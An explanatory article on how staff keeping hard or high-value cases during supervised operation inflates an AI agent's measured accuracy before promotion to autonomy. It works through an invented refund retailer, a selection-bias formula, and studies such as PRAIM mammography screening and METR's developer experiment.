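# When staff stop keeping the hard cases: case mix and AI agent accuracy before and after promotion to autonomy

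## Supervised operation, promotion, and the cases staff keep for themselves

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that reads a request, looks up what it needs in a company's systems and makes changes there on its own. Companies commonly run a new agent under supervision first, with employees approving its actions or taking over some of its work, and decide later whether it may act alone. The agent's record, the share of cases it got right under supervision, is natural evidence for that decision. But staff often keep the difficult, ambiguous or expensive cases for themselves during those months, so the record covers an easier set of cases than the agent will handle alone. Its accuracy can therefore drop once it acts alone, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

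Refund claims are a good example because they range from trivial to contentious and vendors already sell agents that settle them. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, described one from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. When a customer receives the wrong item, the agent verifies the order, confirms the wrong delivery, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the claim to a person if the sum exceeds a limit set by the company or if the claim calls for human judgment. This is AWS's own account of how the agent is designed to work, and it is not evidence of how often the refunds are correct.

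TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* separates three levels of service work: answering a question, looking inside a customer's account, and changing something for the customer. For refunds, these are explaining the returns policy, finding the order, and paying out money. The company can correct a wrong explanation with a second message, but a wrong payment is harder to recover. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer goes without the money until somebody notices.

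The example from here on is an invented online retailer that receives 1,000 refund claims a week and has had an agent working on them for three months.

### What supervision looks like, and what promotion changes

Supervised operation is the period when people review the agent's work, approve it or can take it over. At the retailer, the agent prepares each refund and a clerk releases the money. Other clerks watch the agent's live chats with customers and can step in.

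*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which customer service workers watched an AI agent's chats and stepped in when needed. It took place in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, and involved 647 workers. Alibaba classed each incoming chat as suitable for the agent if the issue was standard, and otherwise as one for a person. Fewer than one chat in ten was classed as suitable for the agent. Each of those had a designated worker who could follow it on a dedicated screen and remained responsible for finishing it. A monitoring algorithm also flagged chats that seemed to be going wrong, and the worker then took them over and completed them. The workers also handled ordinary chats of their own throughout.

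Promotion is the decision to let the agent act without case-by-case human approval. In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, describes the company's approach as keeping people "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". He means that managers define what an agent may do and which data it may reach. Promotion leaves people with a similar role. At the retailer, a manager would set a ceiling on refunds, and no clerk would look at the individual payments below it.

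That definition doesn't require staff to stop picking claims out of the queue. But it is hard to promote an agent without also ending the picking, because one reason for promotion is to free staff time, and the clerks whose time it frees are the ones who were doing the picking.

### Four ways a claim can leave the agent's queue

When a customer reports that a $180 coat arrived with a torn lining, the retailer's system stores the order number, the value, the type of item and the reason she chose from a menu. Her claim is now part of intake, which is all the cases that arrive, before anyone decides who handles them. The retailer can use these details to sort intake into segments, such as "clothing, damaged, under $250". The case mix of a set of claims is the share of easy, ambiguous, complex and high-value claims in it. The case mix of the claims the agent ends up handling differs from that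 of intake to the extent that people have taken out particular kinds of claim.

A written routing rule may remove a claim from the agent's queue immediately. The retailer sends everything above $250 to a person, so a $900 television leaves the queue and the coat stays in it. Such rules can be written in code. A post by AWS gives an example for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, in which an agent may approve a benefit renewal only if the system has detected no change in income and the model's confidence score is at least 0.92. A further clause forbids automatic approval whenever income has changed and sends the case to a caseworker. The two conditions affect the case mix differently. A change of income is a fact about the household, so anyone can count how many cases it removes. The confidence threshold leaves the agent with the cases on which the model is most confident, so it deliberately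 sorts cases by difficulty if the scores are any good, and nobody can tell from the claim form alone which side of the threshold a case will fall on.

The coat is under the limit, but the claim may still never reach the agent. A clerk looking over the queue that morning sees a blurred photograph and two earlier complaints from the same customer, and assigns the claim to herself. No rule told her to, and the system records her name but not her reason. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI whose reliability varies sharply from task to task, offers one explanation of how such habits could arise, not an observation of a workplace. Managers see strong benchmark scores and mandate use. Workers who are short of time hand over marginal cases they would have done better to keep, quality incidents follow, trust erodes, and informal norms then confine the AI to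 "safe" tasks. The retailer's clerk may have seen the agent refuse a valid claim over a bad photograph in its second week, and have kept such claims ever since.

Both the $250 rule and the clerk's private choice are forms of diversion: a person sends a case to a human before the agent works on it, whether or not a written rule says so. (Where software applies the rule, the person is whoever wrote it.)

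If nobody diverts the coat case, the agent starts work. It asks for a clearer photograph, the customer answers that she has already sent two, and a clerk following the chat steps in. Taking a case from the agent after it has started is called a takeover. Takeovers can be common under supervision. Wang and colleagues count 11,069 chats that Alibaba's agent handled under supervision. Workers took over 12.3% of them on their own initiative. The monitoring algorithm called workers in on another 52.7%, mostly because the agent couldn't solve the customer's problem and less often because the customer had become frustrated. The agent finished the remaining 35%, or 3,874 chats, without help, all of which Alibaba had already picked out as standard.

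How a company counts takeovers therefore matters a good deal. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. That seems a fair way to bill, but a manager who took the agent's case count from such an invoice would leave out every takeover, and so miss many of the cases the agent was struggling with.

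The customer can also ask for a person, either before the agent replies or partway through. National Law Review's *California's New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* describes Assembly Bill 1609, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in national gross annual revenue that serve Californian customers. During business hours, they must offer a simple way to ask for a live representative. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or give her an appointment within one business day. Customers with odd or long-running problems probably ask for a person sooner than those with simple ones. This would leave the agent with easier cases, as a clerk's choices do, although here the company does not make the choice.

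### Measured accuracy and full-mix accuracy

Clerks diverted 300 of the retailer's 1,000 claims that week and the agent handled the other 700, so the agent's coverage, the share of intake it handles, was 70%. (For simplicity, the example has no clerk taking over a claim from the agent and no customer asking for a person.) A quality team checked the 700 and found that the agent had settled 665 correctly. Its measured accuracy, the share of correct outcomes among the cases it handled, was 95%.

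Full-mix accuracy is the share of correct outcomes the agent would reach if it handled every incoming claim. The retailer cannot calculate it from the week's results, because the agent never tried the other 300 claims. The overstatement is measured accuracy minus full-mix accuracy, and its size depends on how many claims the clerks diverted and how badly the agent would have done on them.

Vendors report similar quantities under other names. Intercom defines the involvement rate of Fin, its customer service agent, as the share of all conversations in which Fin was involved, which is much the same as coverage. The resolution rate is the share of those conversations that Fin resolved, so it excludes conversations that went straight to a person. Intercom calls the product of the two rates the automation rate.

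Small changes in how conversations are counted can change these figures even when the agent stays the same. Intercom used to count Fin as involved in conversations where it was active but never had the chance to answer, and then stopped doing so. Suppose that, by the old definition, Fin was involved in 800 of 1,000 conversations and resolved 490, but never had a chance to answer in 100 of the 800. Its resolution rate is 490 out of 800 (about 61%) under the old definition and 490 out of 700 (70%) under the new one. The automation rate is 490 out of 1,000 (49%) under both, so it is the safer figure to compare across the change.

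The denominator can also be wrong because the system doesn't see every conversation. According to Intercom's help pages, involvement can read 100% when Intercom doesn't see a company's full support volume, for instance because the company runs Fin alongside another vendor's software and hasn't turned on conversation syncing. Every eligible conversation that Intercom does see then counts as one involving Fin. A manager who looked only at that dashboard would conclude that nobody was diverting conversations away from Fin.

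"Correct" also needs a definition. According to Fin's documentation, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms it with a reply such as "that helped", or if she neither asks for the support team nor writes a negative answer. A conversation in which the customer gives up on a valid refund and closes the window would meet the second condition. Even sensible measures can give different results. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that after chats the agent finished alone, customers came back about the same problem within seven days no more often than after comparable chats handled by people, but they rated the service 0.858 points lower on a five-point scale. For refunds, the most useful definition is probably that the right customer received the right sum under the company's policy, and that a person who checked the claim afterwards agrees.

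Diversion can inflate the agent's record even if reviewers never edit its drafts, because it changes which claims the agent handles. Reviewers who correct drafts before they take effect create a separate problem, since their corrections change the outcomes of claims the agent did handle.

### The agent alone, and the agent with its clerks

The retailer's 95% figure is correct, and an auditor who regraded all 700 claims would find no falsified entries or lenient grading. But the figure reflects both the agent's work and the judgment of clerks who know which refunds to keep away from it. As long as the retailer keeps this arrangement, it can expect about 95% accuracy on the claims the agent handles, and that may be a perfectly good way to run a refund desk.

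Promotion removes most of the clerks' role, so the agent now gets the claims with blurred photographs and the customers on their third complaint. The record from supervised operation includes too few of these cases, if any, to show how well the agent handles them. Another three months with the same clerks working the same queue would give a more precise estimate of the agent's accuracy on the claims the clerks pass to it, but not on the ones they keep.

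The record overstates the agent's accuracy only if the agent does worse on the diverted claims than on the others, and claims that are hard or risky for a clerk may not be hard for a language model. The retailer's rule keeps back the claim for a $900 television because a mistake would be expensive, but the claim may be a plain case of the wrong item in the box, which the agent would settle as easily as a $20 one. I expect overstatement to be more common than understatement, since the clerks have watched the agent and keep back what they have seen it fail at, but the retailer has to check this for its own claims.

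Clerks may have good reasons for keeping these cases and no intention of making the agent look better than it is. A case can turn emotional, policy-heavy or, in TechTarget's words, "operationally messy", and a clerk who sees that coming and keeps the case is looking after the customer. Some evidence suggests that stepping in early helps. In the Taobao experiment, ratings fell by 0.524 points, compared with similar chats that people handled throughout, when a worker took over on her own initiative, and by 0.928 points when she took over only after the algorithm detected frustration. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to timing, though part of it may come from which chats the workers chose to take over. Even so, a supervisor at the retailer would have no reason to tell her clerks to stop stepping in early.

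The promotion decision therefore depends partly on which routes to staff will close. Takeovers and clerks' unrecorded choices to keep a case will largely end, because both need someone watching. Customers will still have the right to ask for a person, which larger companies in California will be required to honor. The written rule will last as long as the retailer keeps it in force. If the $250 limit stays, the agent still won't receive the television claim after promotion, and the retailer can measure the agent's accuracy on claims under $250, including those that clerks had been quietly keeping. If a manager raises the limit to $1,000 six months later because of a good record, the agent will start receiving television claims, on which it has no record.

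## Calculating how much diversion inflates measured accuracy

The retailer can count the claims its clerks kept, 300 of 1,000 in the first week, but it doesn't know how the agent would have done with them. A short formula shows how much the share of claims kept and the accuracy the agent would have had on them each add to the overstatement.

### The overstatement identity

Suppose the agent took over the whole queue. Seventy percent of its claims would be of the kind it handles today, and it would presumably go on getting 95% of those right. The other 30% would be the claims that clerks now divert. Full-mix accuracy is the average over the two groups, weighted by their size:

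full-mix accuracy = coverage × accuracy on handled cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on diverted cases

Measured accuracy is just the accuracy on handled cases. Subtracting full-mix accuracy from it leaves

overstatement = (1 − coverage) × (accuracy on handled cases − accuracy on diverted cases)

Suppose staff divert 30% of claims and the agent gets 95% of the rest right. If it would get 80% of the diverted claims right, measured accuracy is overstated by 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points, and full-mix accuracy is 90.5%.

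Because the overstatement is the product of the two terms, it stays small when clerks divert few cases. If they divert 5% of intake, it can't exceed five points, even if the agent would fail on every diverted claim. This limit doesn't apply to cost.

The identity leaves out reviewers' corrections to the agent's drafts. Losing those at promotion comes on top.

### A week of 1,000 claims

In a later week, the retailer sorts its 1,000 claims into three segments: 700 routine, 200 ambiguous and 100 high-value. The ambiguous claims involve blurred photographs or disputes about what was in the box. The high-value claims concern large orders, many from business customers. Clerks choose to keep most of the ambiguous claims. The $250 rule sends them all but ten of the high-value claims, and in those ten the customer is claiming for one cheap item in a large order.

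| Segment | Claims | Diverted | Handled by agent | Agent's accuracy | Errors under supervision | Errors if the agent handles everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 35 (5%) | 665 | 97% | 20 | 21 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 | 85% | 12 | 30 |
| High-value | 100 | 90 (90%) | 10 | 70% | 3 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 245 | 755 | | 35 | 81 |

The agent gets 720 of its 755 claims right, so its measured accuracy is 95.4%. It would get 919 of all 1,000 claims right, or 91.9%, so diversion inflates its measured accuracy by about 3.5 points. The identity gives the same gap. The agent would be right on 81.2% of the 245 diverted claims, which is 14.2 points below its measured accuracy, and 0.245 × 14.2 is about 3.5.

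The table assumes that, within a segment, the agent would do as well on the claims clerks keep as on the ones they pass to it. Clerks probably also keep the hardest claims within each segment, and if so the true gap is larger.

With a gap of 3.5 points, a manager who expected the record to hold would plan for about 46 errors a week on 1,000 claims and get 81. The errors also differ in cost. Suppose a mistake costs the retailer $50 on a routine claim, $200 on an ambiguous one and $5,000 on a high-value one, where it may lose a business customer.

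| Segment | Cost of one error | Weekly cost under supervision | Weekly cost if the agent handles everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $50 | $998 | $1,050 |
| Ambiguous | $200 | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| High-value | $5,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| All | | $18,398 | $157,050 |

The agent's errors rise 2.3 times and their cost rises about 8.5 times. Nearly all of the increase comes from high-value claims, because the agent now handles a hundred of them a week, up from ten.

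This suggests a cheaper form of promotion, in which the retailer keeps the $250 ceiling but stops clerks from privately choosing which claims to handle themselves. The agent then handles 910 claims and gets 94.1% of them right, and its errors cost $22,050 a week, about 1.2 times the present figure.

### Why more cases do not shrink the gap

A longer trial with the same clerks would not bring the record closer to the truth. Meng (2018) explained why in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, using opinion polls and administrative records as examples. He asked how far the average of data not drawn at random can be from the average of the whole population.

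His result carries over directly. Give every claim a number R, which is 1 if the agent handled it and 0 if a clerk did. Give it a second number G, which is 1 if the agent got it right, or would have. Measured accuracy is the average of R × G divided by the average of R, which is coverage. Subtracting the average of G, which is full-mix accuracy, leaves the covariance of R and G divided by coverage. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(coverage × (1 − coverage)). Putting these together gives

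overstatement = correlation between R and G × √((1 − coverage) / coverage) × standard deviation of G

The standard deviation of G is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is full-mix accuracy. For the 1,000 claims, the three terms are 0.223, 0.570 and 0.273, and their product is again 3.5 points. The two forms are algebraically the same, but the first is easier to calculate, while the correlation form separates how the clerks select claims from how many they take.

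Neither form contains the number of claims. If the clerks keep choosing in the same way, a longer trial doesn't change the coverage, the correlation or the overstatement. More claims only reduce the random error, so the usual 95% confidence interval narrows around the wrong figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves"). The interval runs from 93.9% to 96.9% after one week and from 95.0% to 95.8% after thirteen weeks and 9,815 claims, while full-mix accuracy is still 91.9%.

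He also divides the error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size. This ratio grows with the square root of the population. For the retailer, it is about 7 after one week and 25 after thirteen.

He also calculates the size of the random sample that would give an equally accurate estimate. His main case is the 2016 US presidential election, where polling data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and saying so in a survey. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, give about as good an estimate of Trump's support as a random sample of 400. The retailer's correlation is far larger. By the same formula, its record is equivalent to about 60 claims drawn at random from intake, and that number would be about the same after a year.

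The retailer can't calculate the correlation from the record alone. As Meng points out, R is 1 for everyone in the sample, so the sample contains no direct information about how R and G are related. That information has to come from the diverted claims, which are outside the record.

Wrong grades are a separate problem, because the identity applies only if the recorded outcomes can be trusted, and records of agents' work often can't be. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 agent systems for Salesforce, which sells customer management software, on 555 simulated tasks that involve changing customer records. For the four systems on which it compared grading methods, judging only the agent's replies gave success rates 10.5 to 11 points higher than also checking what the agent had done. Customers are not much better placed to judge. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues,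 2026) used software to play the customer in calls to voice agents about utility bills. Of the 2,072 calls in which the simulated customer considered its goal met, 54.2% had failed. A retailer that graded its 755 claims from chat transcripts could have an error of this kind on top of its 3.5 points.

Fixing G at 0 or 1 is also a simplification, because an agent may settle a claim correctly on one attempt and not on the next. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 of 555 tasks in each of two rounds, but the result changed between rounds on 30 tasks. The identity still holds on average if G is the agent's chance of settling the claim correctly.

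### When the gap is zero or negative

If clerks take claims whenever the queue gets long, without looking at them first, they might keep 24.5% of every segment. The agent still handles 755 claims, but it now gets 91.9% of them right, and the overstatement is zero. This holds whenever diversion is unrelated to whether the agent would fail, even if it isn't random. For example, a clerk who keeps every claim written in French changes the case mix, but she doesn't distort measured accuracy if the agent handles French as well as English.

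At the other extreme, clerks who could foresee all 81 failures would keep exactly those claims, and the agent would score 100%. That would overstate its accuracy by 8.1 points, the maximum possible for this agent. The agent's weaknesses therefore show up less in its record when the clerks know them better.

The gap is negative when staff keep the easy cases. Suppose the ceiling no longer applies and the retailer pays clerks a bonus for each claim they close, so they keep half the routine claims and 5% of the ambiguous ones. The agent then handles 640 claims and gets 89.2% right, 2.7 points below its full-mix accuracy. A retailer that required 90% before promotion would reject the agent, even though its full-mix accuracy of 91.9% meets the standard.

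### Finished, started or received

So far, clerks have not taken over any of the agent's claims partway through. Suppose they now take over 60 of its 755 claims. The agent would have got 40 of these right and 20 wrong, and the clerks settle 57 correctly. The agent finishes the other 695 alone, 680 of them correctly. The retailer can report at least five accuracy figures for the same agent in the same week.

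| Cases counted | Calculation | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent finished alone | 680 of 695 | 97.8% |
| Claims it started, graded on the final outcome, whoever finished them | 737 of 755 | 97.6% |
| Claims it started, graded on what it would have done alone | 720 of 755 | 95.4% |
| Claims it started, with every takeover as a failure | 680 of 755 | 90.1% |
| All intake, counting only claims it settled correctly alone | 680 of 1,000 | 68.0% |

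None of these figures equals the full-mix accuracy of 91.9%. Dropping the takeovers gives the highest figure and raises the overstatement from 3.5 to 5.9 points. The effect is the same as if the clerks had diverted those 60 claims at the start, so coverage in the identity is 69.5% instead of 75.5%.

Counting final outcomes inflates the agent's measured accuracy nearly as much, because it credits the agent with work that clerks did. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that human intervention preserved service quality when the agent could not solve the customer's problem. Good final outcomes on such chats are therefore little evidence of the agent's accuracy.

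Counting every takeover as a failure understates the agent's accuracy, since clerks also step in on claims that would have gone well. The 95.4% describes the agent's own work most fairly, but calculating it requires somebody to work out what the agent would have done on the 60 claims. A retailer that hasn't done that can at least report the 97.8%, the 90.1% and the number of takeovers together. The 68% is useful for planning staff numbers, but it reflects both the agent's ability and the clerks' decisions about which claims to give it.

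In the Taobao figures, the agent finished 35% of its supervised chats without help, but these made up less than 3.5% of all incoming chats because fewer than one in ten went to the agent.

Researchers also have to choose which cases to count. Meyer and colleagues ran 4,200 calls and excluded 402 because the simulated customer had departed from its instructions, the grading was wrong or the platform had failed. Only 36 of the excluded calls had passed, so leaving them out raised the success rate from 27.2% to 29.1%. They had good reasons for the exclusions and published both figures. A company that drops takeovers from its count could also publish both.

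### Comparing the agent with the clerks

If a manager also compares the agent with her clerks, the case mix can reverse the result. In a well-known example from medicine, Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986) reported in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* that open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), while a less invasive operation through a small puncture in the skin succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%).

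*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) groups the same patients by stone size. Open surgery had a higher success rate for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Its overall rate was lower because large stones are harder to treat, and 263 of its 350 patients had them, compared with 80 of the 350 who had the other operation. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

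The retailer's clerks are in the same position as open surgery. Suppose they settle 99% of routine claims correctly, 95% of ambiguous ones and 90% of high-value ones, which is better than the agent in every segment. They still get only 93.7% right overall on the 245 claims they kept, against the agent's 95.4%, so the agent looks more accurate on a chart of the two totals.

The clerks' errors also belong in the cost calculation. At these rates they cost about $46,200 a week, which brings the refund desk's total loss under supervision to about $64,600 a week. Promotion without a ceiling multiplies that loss by 2.4. This is a fairer basis for the decision than the 8.5-fold increase for the agent alone, though it is still large.

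### How realistic are the assumed accuracies?

The accuracies of 97%, 85% and 70% are invented, and agents generally score well below them in recent tests on simulated customer service work. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the best of the 16 systems passed 83.6% of all tasks. On customer support, the hardest of nine business areas, the systems averaged 56% and the best reached 68%. A company's routine refunds are probably easier than these test tasks, some of which deliberately involve adversarial customers or forbidden actions.

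The size of the overstatement depends more on how far accuracy falls from easy to hard cases than on the general level of accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues had the person who wrote each task label it easy, medium or hard. Every system did worse on harder tasks, and the fall from easy to hard ranged from 5 to 27 points. The retailer's 27-point fall is at the top of that range.

Other tests show steeper falls, on tasks less like refunds. When Meyer and colleagues were developing their utility calls, a reference agent succeeded on 84% of cases with one request, 74% with two, 63% with three and 25% with four. *VAmoS Part Deux* cautions that its groups of final calls contain different tasks, so the number of requests may not be the only cause, and that caution applies to these figures too. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of 58 tasks, pooled the attempts of 24 models and found success rates from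 12.5% on the hardest task to 87.5% on the easiest.

*When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) is the closest match to the retailer's case. It tested agents on simulated returns, exchanges, cancellations and airline bookings. A language model played the customer, and the agent passed if the company's records ended up correct and the customer had been told what she needed to know. A second model read the transcripts and marked requests involving what the paper calls operational conflict, such as when a customer changes her mind as the agent is about to act, or wants an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise.

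A clerk might well keep conflict requests like these. We can use the published counts to calculate the agent's accuracy on the other requests, and so how much its record would have overstated its accuracy if staff had kept all the conflict requests and no others.

| Tasks, agent and simulated customer | Conflict requests | Other requests | All requests | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
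| Retail, Gemini 3.5, customer Gemini 3.5 | 67.2% | 90.6% | 78.1% | 12.5 |
| Retail, ChatGPT 5.5, customer Gemini 2.5 | 78.7% | 90.6% | 84.2% | 6.4 |
| Retail, Gemini 3.5, customer Gemini 2.5 | 60.7% | 56.6% | 58.8% | −2.2 |
| Airline, ChatGPT 5.5, customer Gemini 2.5 | 55.0% | 86.7% | 74.0% | 12.7 |
| Airline, Gemini 3.5, customer Gemini 2.5 | 45.0% | 83.3% | 68.0% | 15.3 |

Four of the five gaps are larger than the retailer's 3.5 points, partly because conflict requests made up a larger share of the tasks (54% in retail and 40% in airline) than the 24.5% of claims that the retailer's clerks divert. The fifth gap is slightly negative, so requests that look harder to a reader are not always harder for the agent.

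The table probably overstates the effect of diversion, for two reasons. First, the second model judged conflict from transcripts of the agent's own attempts, and may have rated some conversations as more conflicted because they went badly. Second, real clerks couldn't divert all these requests on arrival. When Chen and colleagues built a router to spot difficult retail requests, most of those it caught looked routine at first and became difficult only as the conversation went on. At the retailer, such claims would reach the agent and appear in its record as takeovers or errors.

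The retailer's week looks better if we assume the 5-point fall at the bottom of Banerjee and colleagues' range, so that the agent is right on 97% of routine claims, 94.5% of ambiguous ones and 92% of high-value ones. If the clerks divert claims as before, measured accuracy is 96.7% and full-mix accuracy is 96.0%, an overstatement of only 0.7 points. But promotion can be expensive even when this gap is small. The weekly cost of the agent's errors still rises from about $5,900 to $43,250, or 7.4 times as much, because the agent goes from handling ten high-value claims a week to a hundred.

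## Finding out from staff which cases they keep, and why

The calculations above assumed the retailer's diversion rates. A real company would have to find out its own, and its system may not record why a clerk keeps a claim. The easiest way to learn the reason is to ask the clerks, and then sit beside a few of them while they work through a queue. This takes a few days and is worth doing before anyone analyses the logs, because the analyst will then know what to look for. Researchers in a large study of breast cancer screening in Germany nearly drew the wrong conclusions because they had not had such a conversation.

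### Radiologists who changed software between examinations

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of whether radiologists find as many cancers with the help of an AI system as without it. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-ray images. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, and they recall the woman for more tests if the suspicion remains.

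The AI system came from Vara, a Berlin company that employs some of the study's authors. It was part of a viewer, the software in which a radiologist opens images and submits her report. The system tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as "normal". If the radiologist found nothing in one of the roughly 1.5% that it scored as highly suspicious, an alert then marked the suspicious region and prompted her to reconsider. The other examinations got no label.

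For every examination, each radiologist could choose between this viewer and the one she already used. Eisemann and colleagues put an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had submitted the report from the AI viewer, and in the control group if neither had. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. Most of the 119 radiologists contributed to both groups.

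While the data were still coming in, the researchers learned from feedback sessions with users that some radiologists had developed a habit of reading all the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switching to their old software for the rest.

Their reasons were mostly about the software, not how good the AI was on difficult images. The "normal" tag was visible in the worklist before a radiologist had chosen a viewer, and a separate tab listed the normal examinations for quick reading. The AI viewer at first had no synchronised zoom, which enlarges a woman's four images together and helps with suspicious ones. Marks drawn in one viewer didn't display reliably in another, so a radiologist who expected to discuss a case in a consensus conference found it easier to use the same software as her colleagues.

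As a result, 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group had the "normal" tag, against 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues called this selection bias severe and replaced their planned analysis.

### What the correction changed

The new analysis weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on the AI's tag and on the team of radiologists who read them. The weighting changed the results considerably.

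| Measure | AI group, unweighted | Control group, unweighted | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 59.0% | 60.5% | 64.5% | 59.2% |

Before weighting, radiologists in the AI group found about 8% more cancers, but they recalled more women, and a smaller share of those women had cancer. After weighting, they found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and did better on the other three measures, although the difference in recalls could have been due to chance.

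The easier mix made the AI group look worse, the opposite of its effect on the retailer's agent, because PRAIM counted cancers found per 1,000 women. Only 45 of the 262,055 women with a "normal" tag had a confirmed cancer, so a group with more of these women has fewer cancers to find. If the researchers had measured the share of examinations that radiologists read correctly, the easier mix would probably have helped the AI group. The retailer could have the same problem if it judged its agent by fraudulent claims caught per 1,000. Clerks who kept the suspicious claims would leave the agent with few fraudulent ones to catch, and the agent would seem bad at detecting fraud.

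The weighting corrected for the radiologists and the mix together, but the published counts allow a rough separation. If both groups had the same share of normal-tagged examinations as the whole study (56.7%), and nothing else changed, their detection rates would be about 6.9 and 5.6 per 1,000. The mix alone is therefore enough to explain why the gap in detection widened. It can't explain the recalls, because the AI group had the easier examinations and still recalled more women, both among the normal-tagged (12.3 against 10.8 per 1,000) and among the rest (91.6 against 69.9). That difference disappeared only when the weighting also matched the teams, so radiologists who recall many women probably used the AI viewer more.

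When Eisemann and colleagues further adjusted for age, breast density and earlier screening, the 17.6% did not change. They also ran a placebo analysis, repeating the calculation with a pretend intervention in place of the AI while keeping the reading habits. A sound method should find no difference, and the difference was 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They take this to mean that no bias remained, but the interval is wide enough to allow for some, though probably not enough to account for the whole effect.

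The correction was possible only because the AI had scored every woman's images, including those that both radiologists read without it. A company has no such scores for diverted cases that its agent never processes.

PRAIM tested radiologists with AI support, and a person still read every image. The closest it comes to autonomy is a calculation in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% above the control group, with 56.7% less reading. But nobody has observed what happens in this programme when radiologists stop reading those images. The study is good evidence that staff can sort cases without anyone intending it, but it provides little evidence of how far an agent's accuracy falls after promotion.

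### Why the project plan missed it

PRAIM was a careful project. The researchers had registered a protocol, the vendor trained each radiologist before she used the viewer and monitored the AI's predictions throughout, and outcomes came from official screening records. These measures covered the AI and the women screened. Nobody had planned to monitor how radiologists chose their software, because the researchers treated that choice as free and had no reason to expect it to follow the AI's own tags.

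A company's plan for an agent usually lists only the routes that somebody designed, such as the value limit, the confidence threshold and the procedure for handing a customer to a person. It leaves out the habits that staff form once they start using the tool. These habits often develop around time-saving features that nobody thought of as routing, such as a tag or a tab that sorts the queue by difficulty. Staff see no reason to report a habit that they consider a convenient way to work.

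A site manager in PRAIM could not have told from total usage which radiologists were choosing case by case, because some teams rarely used the AI viewer and others nearly always did. Vara also updated the tool ten times during the study and added synchronised zoom, which removed one reason for switching but not the others.

One remedy is to take the choice away from staff. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), another trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, so a radiologist's preference for one viewer could not affect which group a woman was in. An experiment with software developers found that random assignment removes this problem only if staff cannot choose which cases are included.

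### Developers who held back their tasks

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment in August 2025 to learn how much AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. It paid 57 developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task before starting it, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long each task took, and the data cover more than 800 tasks.

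Random assignment made the tasks with and without AI comparable, but only among those developers had submitted. When METR asked, 30% to 50% of developers said they were leaving out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Other people declined to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

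The missing tasks were mostly ones on which AI would have saved a lot of time, so the experiment probably understated AI's benefit. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier study, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Among the 47 newcomers, they took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures weak evidence and likely a lower bound on the time saved. It thinks the selection arose mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI, but also because pay fell from $150 an hour in the earlier study to $50 in this one.

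The experiment measured speed, not accuracy, and no agent acted alone in it. It is relevant here because the developers sorted their work in the opposite direction from a refund clerk who keeps a claim because she fears the agent will get it wrong. They held back the tasks that AI did best, because they feared having to work without it. A retailer that sent a random tenth of its claims to clerks with the agent switched off might find them keeping their most tedious claims out of the draw, and would then underrate its agent. To prevent this, it would have to make the draw when a claim arrives, before any clerk has seen it.

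### What goes into a clerk's decision

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe the choice with a mathematical model. A worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result, redoing the task if she finds a mistake. Let a be the AI's chance of getting the task right, w the worker's own chance, and c the chance that her check catches a mistake (zero if she doesn't check). If she hands the task over, the chance that it ends correctly is

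a + (1 − a) × c × w

She hands it over if the following sum is above zero:

stake × (chance of a correct outcome after handing over − w) + effort saved

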